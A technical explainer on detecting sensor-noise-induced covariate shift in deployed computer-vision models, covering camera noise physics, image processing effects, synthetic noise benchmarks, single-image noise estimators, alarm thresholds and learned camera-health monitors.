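# Detecting Covariate Shift Caused by Sensor Noise in Deployed Computer-Vision Models

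## How sensor noise changes a vision model's inputs

A computer-vision model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that turns an image into a description such as a label or a set of boxes around objects. Its developers train it on a fixed collection of images and measure its accuracy on other, similar images. Once the model is deployed in a car, factory or drone, the camera may start to produce images that differ from these. One common change is noise, which is random variation in pixel values unrelated to the scene. Noise increases in low light, when the sensor runs hot, and when parts age or fail. It can reduce the model's accuracy, but engineers can't measure the drop directly because nobody labels the images the deployed model receives. They therefore monitor the images themselves and raise an alarm when these no longer resemble images from normal operation.

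Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. For an image x with correct label y, the distribution p(x) describes which images the camera delivers and how often, and p(y|x) describes which label is correct for a given image. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety monitors, lists Gaussian noise from a failing sensor as an example. Many shifts don't affect accuracy, so it is better to separate covariate shift from its effect on performance, although the survey describes it as lowering performance. A shift is harmful if it lowers the model's performance by more than a stated tolerance, and benign otherwise.

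### Why the definition fits only approximately

Mild noise fits the definition of covariate shift well, because a grainy photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. Heavy noise can make a 3 look like an 8, so it fits less well.

Sensor noise can destroy the information a model needs to tell two classes apart. For example, when digits are photographed in poor light, the strokes may barely stand out from the paper. Suppose a 3 and an 8 differ only in the 20 pixels that close the loops on the left, each by 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a pixel value on that scale, and multiplying it by 255 converts it to grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, 3s and 8s are equally common, and the limits at black and white are ignored, the lowest error rate any model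 can achieve is Φ(−D/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D = 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45 is the distance between the two clean images. This error rate is about 0.3% at σ = 0.08 (20 grey levels) and 28% at σ = 0.38 (97 grey levels).

Sensor noise also changes p(y|x). An image with exactly the pixels of the clean 3 is certainly a 3 if it comes from a clean camera. If it comes from a noisy camera with σ = 0.38, the odds that it shows a 3 rather than an 8 are exp(D²/2σ²), which is only 2 to 1, so one such image in three actually shows an 8. At σ = 0.08, the odds are about six million to one, so the shift is covariate shift for all practical purposes.

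The border depends on how the classes differ. If the same 20 pixels differed by 0.8, as they would in crisp black on white, the best classifier would err about once in a million even at σ = 0.38. A distant pedestrian at dusk becomes hard to recognise at much lower noise levels than a lorry in daylight. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of image representations, leaves out the strongest level of ImageNet-C, a widely used collection of artificially damaged photographs, because the damage at that level often hides the target object. Some of the accuracy that a model loses under such noise cannot be recovered by retraining.

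### From photons to grey values

Noise in a camera begins with light. Standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021), the European Machine Vision Association's standard for measuring cameras, describes how a camera converts light into numbers. Photons strike the pixel during the exposure, and the sensor converts a fraction of them, called the quantum efficiency, into electrons. A capacitor turns the electrons' charge into a voltage, an amplifier increases the voltage, and a converter rounds it to a digital grey value. The mean grey value is K(μe + μd), where μe is the mean number of electrons released by light, μd is the mean number present in darkness, and K is the system gain in grey values per electron.

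By the standard's conversion formula, a pixel 3 micrometres on a side, exposed for 10 milliseconds to green light of 1 microwatt per square centimetre, receives about 2,500 photons. A quantum efficiency of 40% turns these into 1,000 electrons, or 20 if the light is a fiftieth as strong.

Photons arrive at random, and their count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If a pixel collects 1,000 electrons on average, the count therefore varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. This is photon noise, also called shot noise, and better electronics cannot remove it. The electronics add read noise, which does not depend on the light. Independent variances add, so if the read noise is 5 electrons, the total noise at 1,000 electrons is √(1,000 + 25) ≈ 32 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 31. At 20 electrons, the noise is √(20 + 25) ≈ 6.7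 and the ratio is about 3. Read noise is negligible in the bright pixel but contributes more variance than photon noise in the dark one.

Dark current consists of electrons freed by heat in the silicon. EMVA treats it as the only temperature-dependent quantity in an ideal camera, and its effect also grows with exposure time. A camera can subtract the average dark signal, but the number of these electrons also varies randomly, and subtraction doesn't remove that variation. If a hot sensor collects 300 of them per exposure, the signal-to-noise ratio of the bright pixel drops from 31 to 27, which hardly matters, but the dark pixel's drops from 3 to about 1.

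Fixed-pattern noise comes from small differences between pixels in offset and sensitivity that stay the same from frame to frame. In a single image it looks like any other noise, but averaging many frames does not remove it. Subtracting one frame from the next largely removes it, so a monitor that uses frame differences cannot detect an increase in it. Quantisation, the rounding to whole grey values, adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.29 of a step and matters only when all other noise is very low.

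Most of this fits in one line:

variance = a × signal + b

The number of electrons released by light has variance μe. The gain multiplies every deviation by K, and hence every variance by K², so photon noise contributes K²μe to the variance of the grey value. Since the signal above the dark level is Kμe, this contribution equals K × signal, and a equals K. Read noise, the fluctuation of the dark current and quantisation do not depend on the light and go into b. *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single-Image Raw-Data* (Foi, Trimeche and colleagues, 2008) sets out this Poisson–Gaussian model for raw images, the unprocessed output of the sensor. *FBI-Denoiser* (2021) writes the variance as α²x + σ², which agrees with the line above because x is the photon count and the recorded signal is αx.

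The two numbers summarize many sources of noise. *Towards General Low-Light Raw Noise Synthesis and Modeling* (2023) lists seven that do not depend on the signal, including reset noise and flicker noise, and two that do: photon noise and the unequal sensitivity of the pixels. For the signal-dependent part, *Rethinking Noise Synthesis and Modeling in Raw Denoising* (2021) puts everything other than photon noise at less than 3%, so the simplification there is mild. *RPG-VST* (2026), a method for denoising raw images, reports heavy-tailed deviations from the fitted straight line, meaning that a few image patches lie much further from it than Gaussian scatter would explain.

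According to *Combining Pre- and Post-Demosaicking Noise Removal for RAW Video* (2024), a and b depend on the sensor and on the ISO value, the photographic measure of gain. A laboratory can find them by recording an evenly lit surface and then recording darkness, but they are usually unknown for video recorded outside the laboratory. *Rawgment* (2022), a method that trains recognition models on raw images with realistic noise, separates the noise that enters before the amplifier from the noise that enters after it. The gain g multiplies only the early noise, so a is proportional to g, and b is g² times the early variance plus the late variance.

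For example, suppose white corresponds to 10,000 electrons at the lowest gain, and the sensor adds 5 electrons of read noise, all before the amplifier. A pixel halfway up the scale then has σ = 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels. In dim light, the camera raises the gain by a factor of 16 to keep the average brightness the same. White then corresponds to 625 electrons, and σ at the same grey rises to 0.029 (7.5 grey levels). At 64 times the lowest gain, with the same average brightness, σ is 0.065 (17 grey levels).

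### What raises the noise in service

Low light is the main cause of sensor noise. The camera compensates by raising the gain, which amplifies the noise along with the signal, so nightfall can set off an alarm even when the camera is working properly. A shorter exposure, chosen to avoid motion blur, has a similar effect because the sensor collects fewer electrons. Heat adds noise by increasing dark current. Older sensors usually have more defective pixels, some of which leak enough dark current to show as bright dots.

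Faults are harder to list. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) identified 26 failures across the parts of a car's front camera (lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image signal processor). They class noise as a failure of the image signal processor, the chip that turns raw data into a finished picture. When its noise reduction stops working, noise already in the raw data reaches the model. For the sensor itself, they list banding (stripes), dead pixels, dust spots, and bright lines where a lidar's laser has damaged the sensor. Their separate entry for heat covers evaporating lubricants and broken focus mechanisms, but not dark current.

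Many of the remaining failures come from the lens. Blur, for example, reduces the fine-grained variation that noise increases. If a camera becomes both noisier and less sharp, a monitor that measures only this variation may therefore show almost normal readings.

Ceccarelli and Secci also tested six object detectors on images with these failures, using 480 street scenes for the single-camera detectors and 500 for the stereo ones. They measured average precision, which summarizes how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. Five hundred dead pixels lowered it only from 88% to 84% in the worst case, and banding lowered it by no more than that. Gaussian noise lowered it steadily over ten strengths from 0.2 to 5. They give no unit for those strengths, which makes the curves hard to use. Noise of 5 grey levels would be faint, yet they label that setting "excessive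 disturbance". They also lacked the data to rate how likely each failure is. The catalogue is most useful as a checklist of what to simulate when testing a monitor.

### From the raw image to the model's input

A model rarely receives raw data. The signal processor changes the noise at nearly every step, so the variance formula above no longer holds. EMVA's linear release assumes white noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and frame to frame, and it excludes cameras whose processing breaks that condition, such as by demosaicing, denoising or sharpening. Jaehne, in *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, observes that a simple linear model without preprocessing is no longer sufficient for a growing number of cameras, and EMVA has added a more general release for them.

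**Gain and white balance.** Digital gain multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. White balance applies a different gain to each colour channel. If the processor doubles the blue channel under warm light, it also doubles the blue noise.

**Demosaicing.** Each pixel of a colour sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. The processor estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. In the simplest method, a missing green value is the average of the four green pixels around it, which halves its noise. The noise level therefore alternates between measured and estimated pixels. Noise also becomes correlated between neighbours, and an estimated green value has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the four measured values it averages.

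Denoising smooths away variation that the processor classifies as noise. It removes most pixel-to-pixel grain, and the noise that remains tends to form blotches several pixels wide. A good denoiser can hide a large rise in sensor noise from everything downstream, but it also removes some fine detail.

**Tone curve.** Cameras brighten shadows with a curve, roughly output = input^(1/2.2), which multiplies noise by its slope. The slope is 5.6 at 1% of full brightness and 0.66 at 50%. Photon noise grows with the square root of the signal x in the raw image, but the curve makes it almost uniform, since √x times the slope varies only as x^(−0.05). Read noise becomes strongest in the shadows. Dark regions are therefore often the noisiest in a finished picture, although they had the least noise in the raw image. *Practical Noise Simulation for RGB Images* (2022) also notes that converting a raw image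 to a standard colour image significantly changes the noise distribution, so it fits its model to finished smartphone images.

Clipping keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to a black pixel, clipping sets the negative values to 0, which raises the mean by 0.4σ and reduces the standard deviation to 0.58σ. At σ = 0.08, a black area in an 8-bit image brightens by about 8 grey levels, and a white area darkens by the same amount. Zero-mean noise can therefore change the average brightness of an image if the scene has large areas near one end of the range.

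JPEG compression removes weak noise almost completely but lets strong noise through, so a slow rise in noise at the sensor can appear as a sudden one in the file. JPEG splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Suppose the step for a fine pattern is 20 grey levels. In a flat grey area, noise must then reach 10 grey levels to survive the rounding. Noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 2 grey levels almost never does, while noise with a σ of 20 does about 62% of the time.

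**Resizing.** Most models take small images, and shrinking a picture usually means averaging neighboring pixels. If the noise is independent, the mean of a 4 × 4 block has one sixteenth of the variance σ² of a single pixel, and therefore a quarter of the noise level. If the noise is correlated, the variance is σ²(1 + 15r)/16, where r is the average correlation between two pixels in the block. With r = 0.2, resizing divides the noise level by 2 instead of 4. Shrinking therefore reduces the blotchy noise left by denoising less than it reduces fine grain. Shrinking by keeping only every fourth pixel does not reduce the noise.

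The measured noise therefore depends on where in the pipeline it is measured. The dim scene above, with 7.5 grey levels of raw noise, would show less than 1 grey level after the image is reduced by a factor of 8 in each direction, if the noise were independent between pixels. A monitor that reads the full frame may therefore report a large change even though almost none of it reaches the model.

### Synthetic noise and the ImageNet-C scale

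Few experiments on monitoring go into such detail. Most take finished photographs and add noise by formula. *ConwayNet* (2026), a study of noise-resistant networks, writes out three of the usual recipes, to which speckle makes a fourth:

- Gaussian noise adds a random number with the same σ to every value, x + ε.
- Shot noise replaces x by a Poisson count with mean cx, divided by c. The variance is x/c, and c is the average count at white.
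- Speckle noise adds xε, so that the noise level is proportional to brightness.
- Salt-and-pepper noise, or impulse noise in its colour form, replaces a fraction of the values by 0 or 1 and leaves the others untouched.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the severity scale that most later work uses. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The paper associates Gaussian noise with low light, shot noise with the discreteness of light, and impulse noise with bit errors. Speckle noise is one of four extra corruptions reserved for validation. The paper describes the severities as running "from negligible to pulverizing". The numbers below come from an adapted copy of the benchmark's code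 in YAMLE, a machine-learning software library, and ConwayNet lists the same five values for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The grey-level equivalents are calculated from these values and ignore clipping.

| Severity | Gaussian σ | Gaussian σ in grey levels | Shot noise: counts at white | Shot noise at mid-grey, in grey levels | Impulse: share of values replaced | Speckle factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
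| 1 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 60 | 23 | 3% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30.6 | 25 | 36 | 6% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 45.9 | 12 | 52 | 9% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66.3 | 5 | 81 | 17% | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 96.9 | 3 | 104 | 27% | 0.60 |

These values apply to images of ordinary size. For images of 32 pixels or fewer on a side, the code uses Gaussian σ of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, so severity 3 on a tiny image has the same σ as severity 1 on a large one. A result given only as "severity 3" is therefore hard to interpret without the image size.

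ImageNet-C's noise is high even at the lowest severity. Sixty counts at white is very little light for a sensor that holds thousands of electrons. The mildest Gaussian level gives a mid-grey pixel a signal-to-noise ratio of about 6, which a raw pixel with 5 electrons of read noise reaches at 56 electrons. The strongest level corresponds to 7 or 8 electrons. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of tiny aerial targets in colour and infrared video, provides a comparison with real images. Its weakest Gaussian noise is 5 grey levels, a quarter of ImageNet-C's, but still about 16.6 times the noise estimated in its clean frames for one type of camera and 7.8 times for the other. This puts the noise in the clean frames at about 0.3 and 0.6 grey levels, so ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise is roughly 30 to 70 times normal. *AVID* cautions that its estimates come from the images and not from a calibration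 of the sensor, but ImageNet-C's noise would still be far above normal if they were off by a factor of two.

Other studies choose noise levels by eye. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) calls Gaussian noise with σ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 mild, moderate and strong, levels chosen in preliminary experiments to match the perceived degradation from other kinds of image damage. On the 0–1 scale, its "moderate" level lies between ImageNet-C's severities 4 and 5. A monitor that detects "mild" noise in such a test may still miss a sensor whose noise drifts from half a grey level to two.

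Noise rated high on the severity scale does not always harm a model's performance. In SwordBench's tests of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy only at severity 3 and above, and shot noise only at severity 4 and above.

Synthetic noise differs from real noise in structure as well as strength. The formulas for synthetic noise treat each pixel and colour channel independently, whereas demosaicing and denoising correlate the noise in neighbouring pixels. If the noise in two adjacent pixels has variance σ² and correlation r, the difference between them has noise variance 2σ²(1 − r). For blotchy noise with r = 0.9, these differences are only about a third as large as for independent noise of the same σ, so a monitor that measures them would miss the blotchy noise if its threshold were set on synthetic noise. Shrinking an image, however, removes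 synthetic noise more thoroughly than correlated noise. The usual benchmarks also add noise to images that are already digital. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) addresses this limitation with ImageNet-ES, a test set photographed with a real camera at various settings. ImageNet-C does include one later step of the processing chain by accident, because Hendrycks and Dietterich store its images as lightly compressed JPEGs.

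### The parts of a monitor

A monitor needs a reference set of stored images, or statistics of them, that represent normal operation. It collects recent images into a window and compares the whole window with the reference set in one test. For this test, it computes a number from the recent images, called the monitored statistic, and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold. Many monitors first reduce each image to a representation, a shorter description such as a network's internal activations, and compute the statistic from that.

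Suppose the statistic is the average noise level in a window of 100 images. In the reference set, single images have a mean noise level of 2.0 grey levels with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the images are independent, the window average has a standard deviation of 0.04. A threshold of 2.12, three of these standard deviations above the mean, gives a false alarm in about 0.13% of windows when there is no shift, or about two a day at one window a minute. If the mean noise level rises to 2.2 grey levels, the test detects the shift in 98% of windows. This probability is the test's power. The detection delay, the time or number of images between the start of the shift and the alarm, is then usually one window.

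The alarm at 2.2 grey levels is statistically correct but probably useless, because so small a change would affect few models. People who run such systems tend to call this a false alarm too, so the term covers an alarm without a shift and, where the context makes it clear, an alarm over a harmless shift. The opposite error is a missed degradation, in which performance drops but the monitor raises no alarm. This can happen when the monitor uses thumbnails while the detector looks for small objects in the full-resolution frame, because averaging removes the noise that hides those objects from the thumbnails. Ferreira and colleagues stress that data unlike the training data can be safe and that similar data can be dangerous, and they would judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions.

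Noise changes a statistic more when the monitored quantity previously varied little. The noise ratio ρ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance that quantity already had. Pixel values across an ordinary photograph might have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Noise of σ = 0.08 then gives ρ = 0.10 and raises the standard deviation by 5%. AVID's weakest level, 5 grey levels of noise, gives ρ = 0.006 and raises it by 0.3%, which is easily lost among the differences between scenes. If the fine-grained variation in flat parts of the same image normally has a standard deviation of 1 grey level, the same noise gives ρ = 25 and increases that standard deviation about fivefold.

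## Measuring the noise level directly from images

Even weak noise shows clearly in the flat parts of an image, and noise-level estimators use this. They remove as much of the scene as possible and return the spread of what remains as the noise level σ.

### Removing the scene

A wavelet transform splits an image into patterns of different sizes. The simplest one, the Haar transform, computes its finest diagonal coefficients from blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. If a block has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, its diagonal coefficient is (a − b − c + d)/2. This is zero where brightness is constant or changes at a steady rate in any direction, but independent noise does not cancel. If the noise in each pixel has standard deviation σ, the four variances add up to 4σ², and dividing by 2 in the formula reduces the variance to σ². The noise in the coefficient therefore has the same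 standard deviation as the noise in one pixel.

Edges and fine texture still produce some large coefficients. The estimator therefore uses the median of the absolute values, which a few large ones barely move. For Gaussian noise this median is 0.6745σ, as Institut Mines-Telecom's *Wavelet denoising* (2018), a set of lecture slides, explains. This gives

σ̂ = median(|finest diagonal coefficients|) / 0.6745

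Suppose σ is 2 grey levels and a tenth of the coefficients come from edges, with magnitudes of about 20. The standard deviation of all the coefficients is then 6.6, more than three times σ, while the median formula gives 2.3.

Methods based on the principal components of image patches use more of the scene's structure. In *An Efficient Statistical Method for Image Noise Level Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Heng (2015) cut the image into overlapping patches of 8 × 8 pixels, each of which is a list of 192 numbers when there are three colour channels. They then compute the eigenvalues of the lists' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the patches along one direction in the 192-dimensional space. Neighbouring pixels in a clean photograph resemble each other, so its patches vary along only a few directions and most eigenvalues are near zero. Independent noise with variance σ² adds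 σ² to every eigenvalue. A noisy image therefore has a few large eigenvalues, which combine scene and noise, and many small ones scattered around σ².

Earlier methods used the smallest eigenvalue as the estimate. Chen and colleagues show that this is too low, because the smallest of many scattered values lies below their average. The error grows as the number of patches falls. For pure noise and 255,025 independent patches, the number in a 512 × 512 image, random-matrix theory puts the smallest of 192 eigenvalues about 5% below σ². With 5,000 patches, the gap is 35%. Methods that first select patches with little texture, such as *An Image Noise Level Estimation Based on Tensor T-Product* (2025), have fewer patches left and so are at greater risk of this error.

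Chen and colleagues instead discard the largest eigenvalue repeatedly until the mean of the remaining eigenvalues equals their median, then use the square root of that mean as the noise estimate. Scene content pulls the mean above the median, so equality suggests that only noise remains. Their theory requires at least 67 of the 192 directions to be free of scene content.

Two frames of a static scene allow a simpler estimate. Subtracting one from the other cancels the scene and leaves noise with variance 2σ², so σ is the standard deviation of the difference divided by √2. Texture does not affect the estimate unless the camera or scene moves. If vibration shifts the picture by a tenth of a pixel, an edge that rises by 50 grey levels per pixel leaves 5 grey levels in the difference. Many video encoders also copy unchanged blocks from the previous frame, which makes the difference zero in those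 blocks however noisy the sensor is. The method therefore suits uncompressed frames from a fixed camera or a stationary vehicle.

Longer sequences of images can be used to measure the noise at every brightness. To calibrate a sensor, *Rawgment* records bursts of raw images of a colour chart and computes the mean and variance of each pixel over time. It doesn't compute the variance across a patch of the chart because the lens makes the patch unevenly bright. Engineers can also use such recordings to check single-image estimators. *Real-world Noisy Image Denoising* (2018) describes photographing an unchanged scene many times, for example 500, and treating the mean as nearly free of noise. Averaging 500 frames reduces independent noise by a factor of about 22. *RENOIR* (2014), a collection of low-light photographs, also uses repeated images of each scene to estimate the noise, either for the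 whole image or for each patch.

The standard deviation of a dark frame, taken with the shutter closed or the lens covered, measures the noise that does not depend on light. Many sensors also have a border of pixels under a metal shield, which provide this measurement in every frame during normal operation. In the earlier example of a hot sensor that collects 300 electrons of dark current per exposure, the noise rises from 5 to 18 electrons in the shielded pixels but only from 32 to 36 in the bright pixel. Monitoring the shielded pixels therefore detects overheating early, but it does not detect a shortage of light or a fault in later processing. The software has to read these pixels before the camera subtracts the black level and clips negative values, because clipping would reduce their standard deviation.

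### Why one image can be enough

An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, a common input size for classifiers, holds 150,528 values. If the noise is independent and Gaussian with the same σ everywhere, and the estimator has removed the scene content, each value is a separate measurement of the noise. Chen and colleagues use the standard result that a variance estimated from s such values scatters around σ² with a variance of 2σ⁴/s. The relative error of the variance estimate is therefore √(2/s), or about 0.4% for 150,528 values, and the relative error of σ is half that.

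The wavelet estimator uses the data less efficiently because it has only one diagonal coefficient for every four pixel values, 37,632 in all, and because estimates based on a median vary more than those based on a variance. Its relative error in σ is 1.17/√37,632, or 0.6%. At a noise level of 2 grey levels, the error is about 0.01 grey levels, so in principle a rise too small for a person to notice could be detected from one frame.

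Correlated noise reduces the number of independent measurements. If denoising leaves 16-pixel blotches whose pixel values vary together, only 9,408 independent measurements remain, and the relative error of the variance grows to 1.5%, which is still small.

Researchers measure much larger errors in practice. Wischow, Irmisch and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Noise Source Estimation of a Camera System*, added simulated noise of known strength to three image collections. Depending on the collection, the root-mean-square error was 1.2 to 4.1 grey levels for a principal-component estimator and 2.4 to 4.7 for an older method that combines flat blocks with filtering. By the formula above, even a patch of 128 × 128 grey pixels allows an error as low as 0.11 grey levels at σ = 20. The limit on these estimators is clearly their assumptions about the scene and the noise, not the number of pixels.

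### What distorts the estimate

Grass, gravel and woven cloth vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does. *Noise-Level Estimation from Single Color Image Using Correlations Between Textures* (2019) calls estimating noise from a single image ill-posed because nobody can completely separate the noise from texture. If filtering leaves texture with a standard deviation of t, the estimate is roughly √(σ² + t²), where σ is the standard deviation of the sensor noise. With t = 2 and σ = 1 grey level, the estimate is 2.2. Doubling the sensor noise raises it only to 2.8, or by 26%. Texture therefore inflates the estimate and hides changes in weak noise, though the same texture would hardly matter at σ = 20.

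Baseline noise estimates can differ widely between sets of street scenes. Wischow and colleagues ran three estimators on the original images of two driving datasets and obtained up to 5 grey levels for KITTI but at most 1.25 for Udacity. Their conclusion that KITTI is noisier is plausible, but neither dataset has a controlled noise level, so some of the difference could come from texture rather than noise.

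Several methods try to remove more of the texture from the noise estimate. A 2019 method assumes that texture is highly correlated between the red, green and blue channels while noise is not. This works less well after demosaicing and colour correction, which mix noise between the channels. *YOND* (2025), a method for raw images, first estimates the noise from flat regions and uses the result to make a denoised copy. It then subtracts the variance of this copy from that of the noisy image, which leaves mostly the variance due to noise.

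Clipping makes the estimate too low, because a pixel stuck at black or white shows no noise. If 40% of a night image is completely black, the diagonal coefficients there are all zero, so the median falls among the smallest coefficients of the remaining area, and the wavelet estimate is 31% of the true σ. If more than half the image is black, the estimate is zero. Excluding clipped pixels before taking the median removes most of this error.

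Even without clipping, a raw image has no single σ, because photon noise increases with the brightness of each pixel, as *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017) points out. If a camera with 5 electrons of read noise turns from a dark wall (20 electrons per pixel) to a bright window (1,000) at the same gain and exposure, the noise estimate rises almost fivefold even though the sensor is working normally. A monitor avoids this by comparing noise only at equal brightness. *Analysis and Extension of the PCA Method* (Colom and Buades, 2016) extends the principal-component approach to estimate a curve of noise against brightness from a single image.

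Denoising and compression can cause an estimator's largest errors, because they remove the fine grain it measures. If the noise has correlation r between horizontally or vertically neighbouring pixels and r² between diagonal ones, the wavelet estimate is σ(1 − r), where σ is the true noise level. That is half the true level at r = 0.5 and a tenth of it at r = 0.9. Principal-component methods have a similar weakness. According to the 2019 paper, they fail when the noise is not white, meaning not equally strong at every scale. For JPEG images and scanned photographs, Colom, Lebrun and colleagues (2014), in *A Non-Parametric Approach for the Estimation of Intensity-Frequency Dependent Noise*, estimate the noise separately for each brightness and spatial frequency, which can capture blotches that an estimate from the finest scale alone would miss.

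Kozlov, Cheremkhin and colleagues observe that most single-image methods measure the noise of the acquired image, not the intrinsic noise of the sensor. The better one to monitor depends on the fault. An ageing sensor is easiest to detect in raw data, because no denoiser has hidden the change. But if the camera's noise reduction stops working, a failure that Ceccarelli and Secci list, the finished image becomes noisier while the raw data stay the same. A system that measures noise in both the raw data and the finished image can distinguish these faults.

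### From an estimate to an alarm

In a hypothetical example, a factory camera inspects parts on a belt, and an engineer runs the wavelet estimator on a week of normal images, all taken at the same gain. (Cameras that change their gain need a separate threshold for each setting.) The estimates average 1.50 grey levels with a standard deviation of 0.20. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only 0.01, so nearly all the variation comes from differences in the parts' surface roughness.

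The monitor averages the estimates in windows of 50 images, one window an hour. Similar parts arrive in batches, so the estimates within a window resemble each other, and the window averages vary more than they would if the images were independent. The engineer computes the window averages of the reference week directly and finds a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts a threshold four standard deviations above the baseline at 1.74. Assuming independence would give a standard deviation of 0.20/√50 = 0.028 and a threshold of 1.61. Under that assumption, the engineer would expect a false alarm about once in four years, but the threshold would actually produce one in 3% of windows, or about five a week.

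Suppose a cooling fan now fails, and the warmer sensor adds noise with σ = 0.8 grey levels. Variances add, so the average estimate rises to √(1.50² + 0.8²) = 1.70. This is below the threshold, and each window has only about a 25% chance of triggering an alarm. If the added noise reaches 1.2 grey levels, the average rises to 1.92 and the chance of an alarm is above 99%. Cumulative-sum charts, which add up small excesses over many windows, would detect the weaker rise sooner.

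### Separating expected noise from a fault

Outdoors, noise rises every evening as the camera turns up its gain. Wischow and colleagues account for this by giving a neural network the camera's settings along with the image. The network takes a greyscale patch of 128 × 128 pixels and estimates photon noise, dark-current noise and readout noise, plus a residual for noise that the settings do not explain. They trained it on about 103,000 patches from nearly clean photographs, with simulated noise from randomly chosen cameras added.

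Of the three versions compared, the first received only the image, the second also received gain, exposure time and sensor temperature, and the third received all of this plus further sensor data such as pixel size and full-well capacity (the number of electrons a pixel can hold). The table gives their root-mean-square errors in grey levels on computer-generated pictures of a village, with the principal-component method for comparison.

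| Estimator | Total noise | Dark-current noise | Readout noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 1.30 | – | – |
| Network, image only | 1.32 | 4.24 | 3.42 |
| Network with gain, exposure time and temperature | 1.08 | 2.83 | 3.39 |
| Network with full sensor data | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The image alone gives a usable estimate of the total noise, but it isn't enough to identify the source, because dark-current and readout noise look nearly alike in a picture. The full version's advantage shrank when Wischow and colleagues used noise recorded from a real Sony sensor. On the village pictures, its error for readout noise was then 1.25 grey levels, compared with 0.75 for the network that received only the image. They attribute this to the difference between simulated and real noise, and consider it a coincidence that the simpler network did better.

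The most useful output for a monitor is the residual, which is the noise level predicted from the settings minus the noise level in the image. A negative residual means the image has more noise than the settings explain. The researchers tested this by adding Gaussian noise with σ = 5 grey levels to images from a cellar. Only the version with full sensor data assigned the added noise to the residual, while the other two spread it over the known sources. A monitor using the residual could avoid raising an alarm at nightfall, when higher gain explains the extra noise, and still detect a damaged sensor.

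The residual is less sensitive to added noise when the image is already noisy. If the settings predict noise of 4 grey levels, added noise of 5 brings the total to 6.4 and the residual to −2.4. If they predict 20, the same added noise brings the total to 20.6 and the residual to only −0.6, which is not much larger than the network's error.

The method may be hard to use on a commercial product. Wischow and colleagues switched off all post-processing in their field recordings, and the network needs sensor data that manufacturers do not always publish. They had to omit several other cameras, including one in a phone, because the makers would release the data only under a non-disclosure agreement. They suggest that automatic countermeasures could eventually use the estimates. Wischow's dissertation, *Camera Self-Health-Maintenance by means of Sensor Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is also about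 camera self-maintenance.

### A learned health score for driver assistance

A noise estimate can miss other camera faults. A covered lens, for instance, produces an even surface, which is ideal for a noise estimator, so σ may look normal even though the picture is useless. In *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) built a surveillance-camera monitor for covered lenses and abrupt lighting changes, and they do not claim that it detects other faults.

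Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, aims for wider coverage. ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems. The monitor handles twelve degradations: fog, rain, snow, low light, exposure shift, defocus, motion blur, glare, vignetting (darkened corners), lens occlusion, JPEG compression and sensor noise. From a single colour image, a neural network estimates which of them are present, how severe each is on a scale from 0 to 1, and which regions of the image are unreliable. The severities s₁ to s₁₂ then give the Global Sensor Health Index:

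H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

H is 1 for a healthy camera. Because the formula multiplies the terms, one severe fault is enough to bring H close to 0. Aher assigned larger exponents to degradations presumed to be more dangerous, from 0.76 for compression to 1.84 for lens occlusion, with 1.05 for sensor noise. In the main experiment, the monitor warns when H falls below 0.8. Noise alone lowers H to this threshold at a severity of about 0.19, and lens occlusion does so at 0.11.

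Aher trained the network on KITTI street scenes with artificial degradations, and used the same formula to calculate each image's correct H from the known severities. The network's average error of 0.064 therefore measures how closely it reproduces the formula. To test whether H is related to lost accuracy, Aher ran YOLOv8n, a small object detector, on images at eleven severities from 0 to 1. Aher counted the detector as failing when its mean average precision dropped by more than 20% relative to clean images. Lead time is the severity at which the detector fails minus the severity at which the monitor first warns.

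For sensor noise, Aher reports a correlation of 0.73 between H and the detector's precision, and "N/F" in place of a lead time. N/F means that the detector did not reach the failure threshold within the tested range, so YOLOv8n kept at least 80% of its precision even under the strongest noise. Aher reports that the monitor gave a warning for all twelve degradations, including noise. If the tolerance is a 20% loss, the noise was a benign shift and the warning was a false alarm in the wider sense. The same holds for defocus, glare, vignetting and exposure shift.

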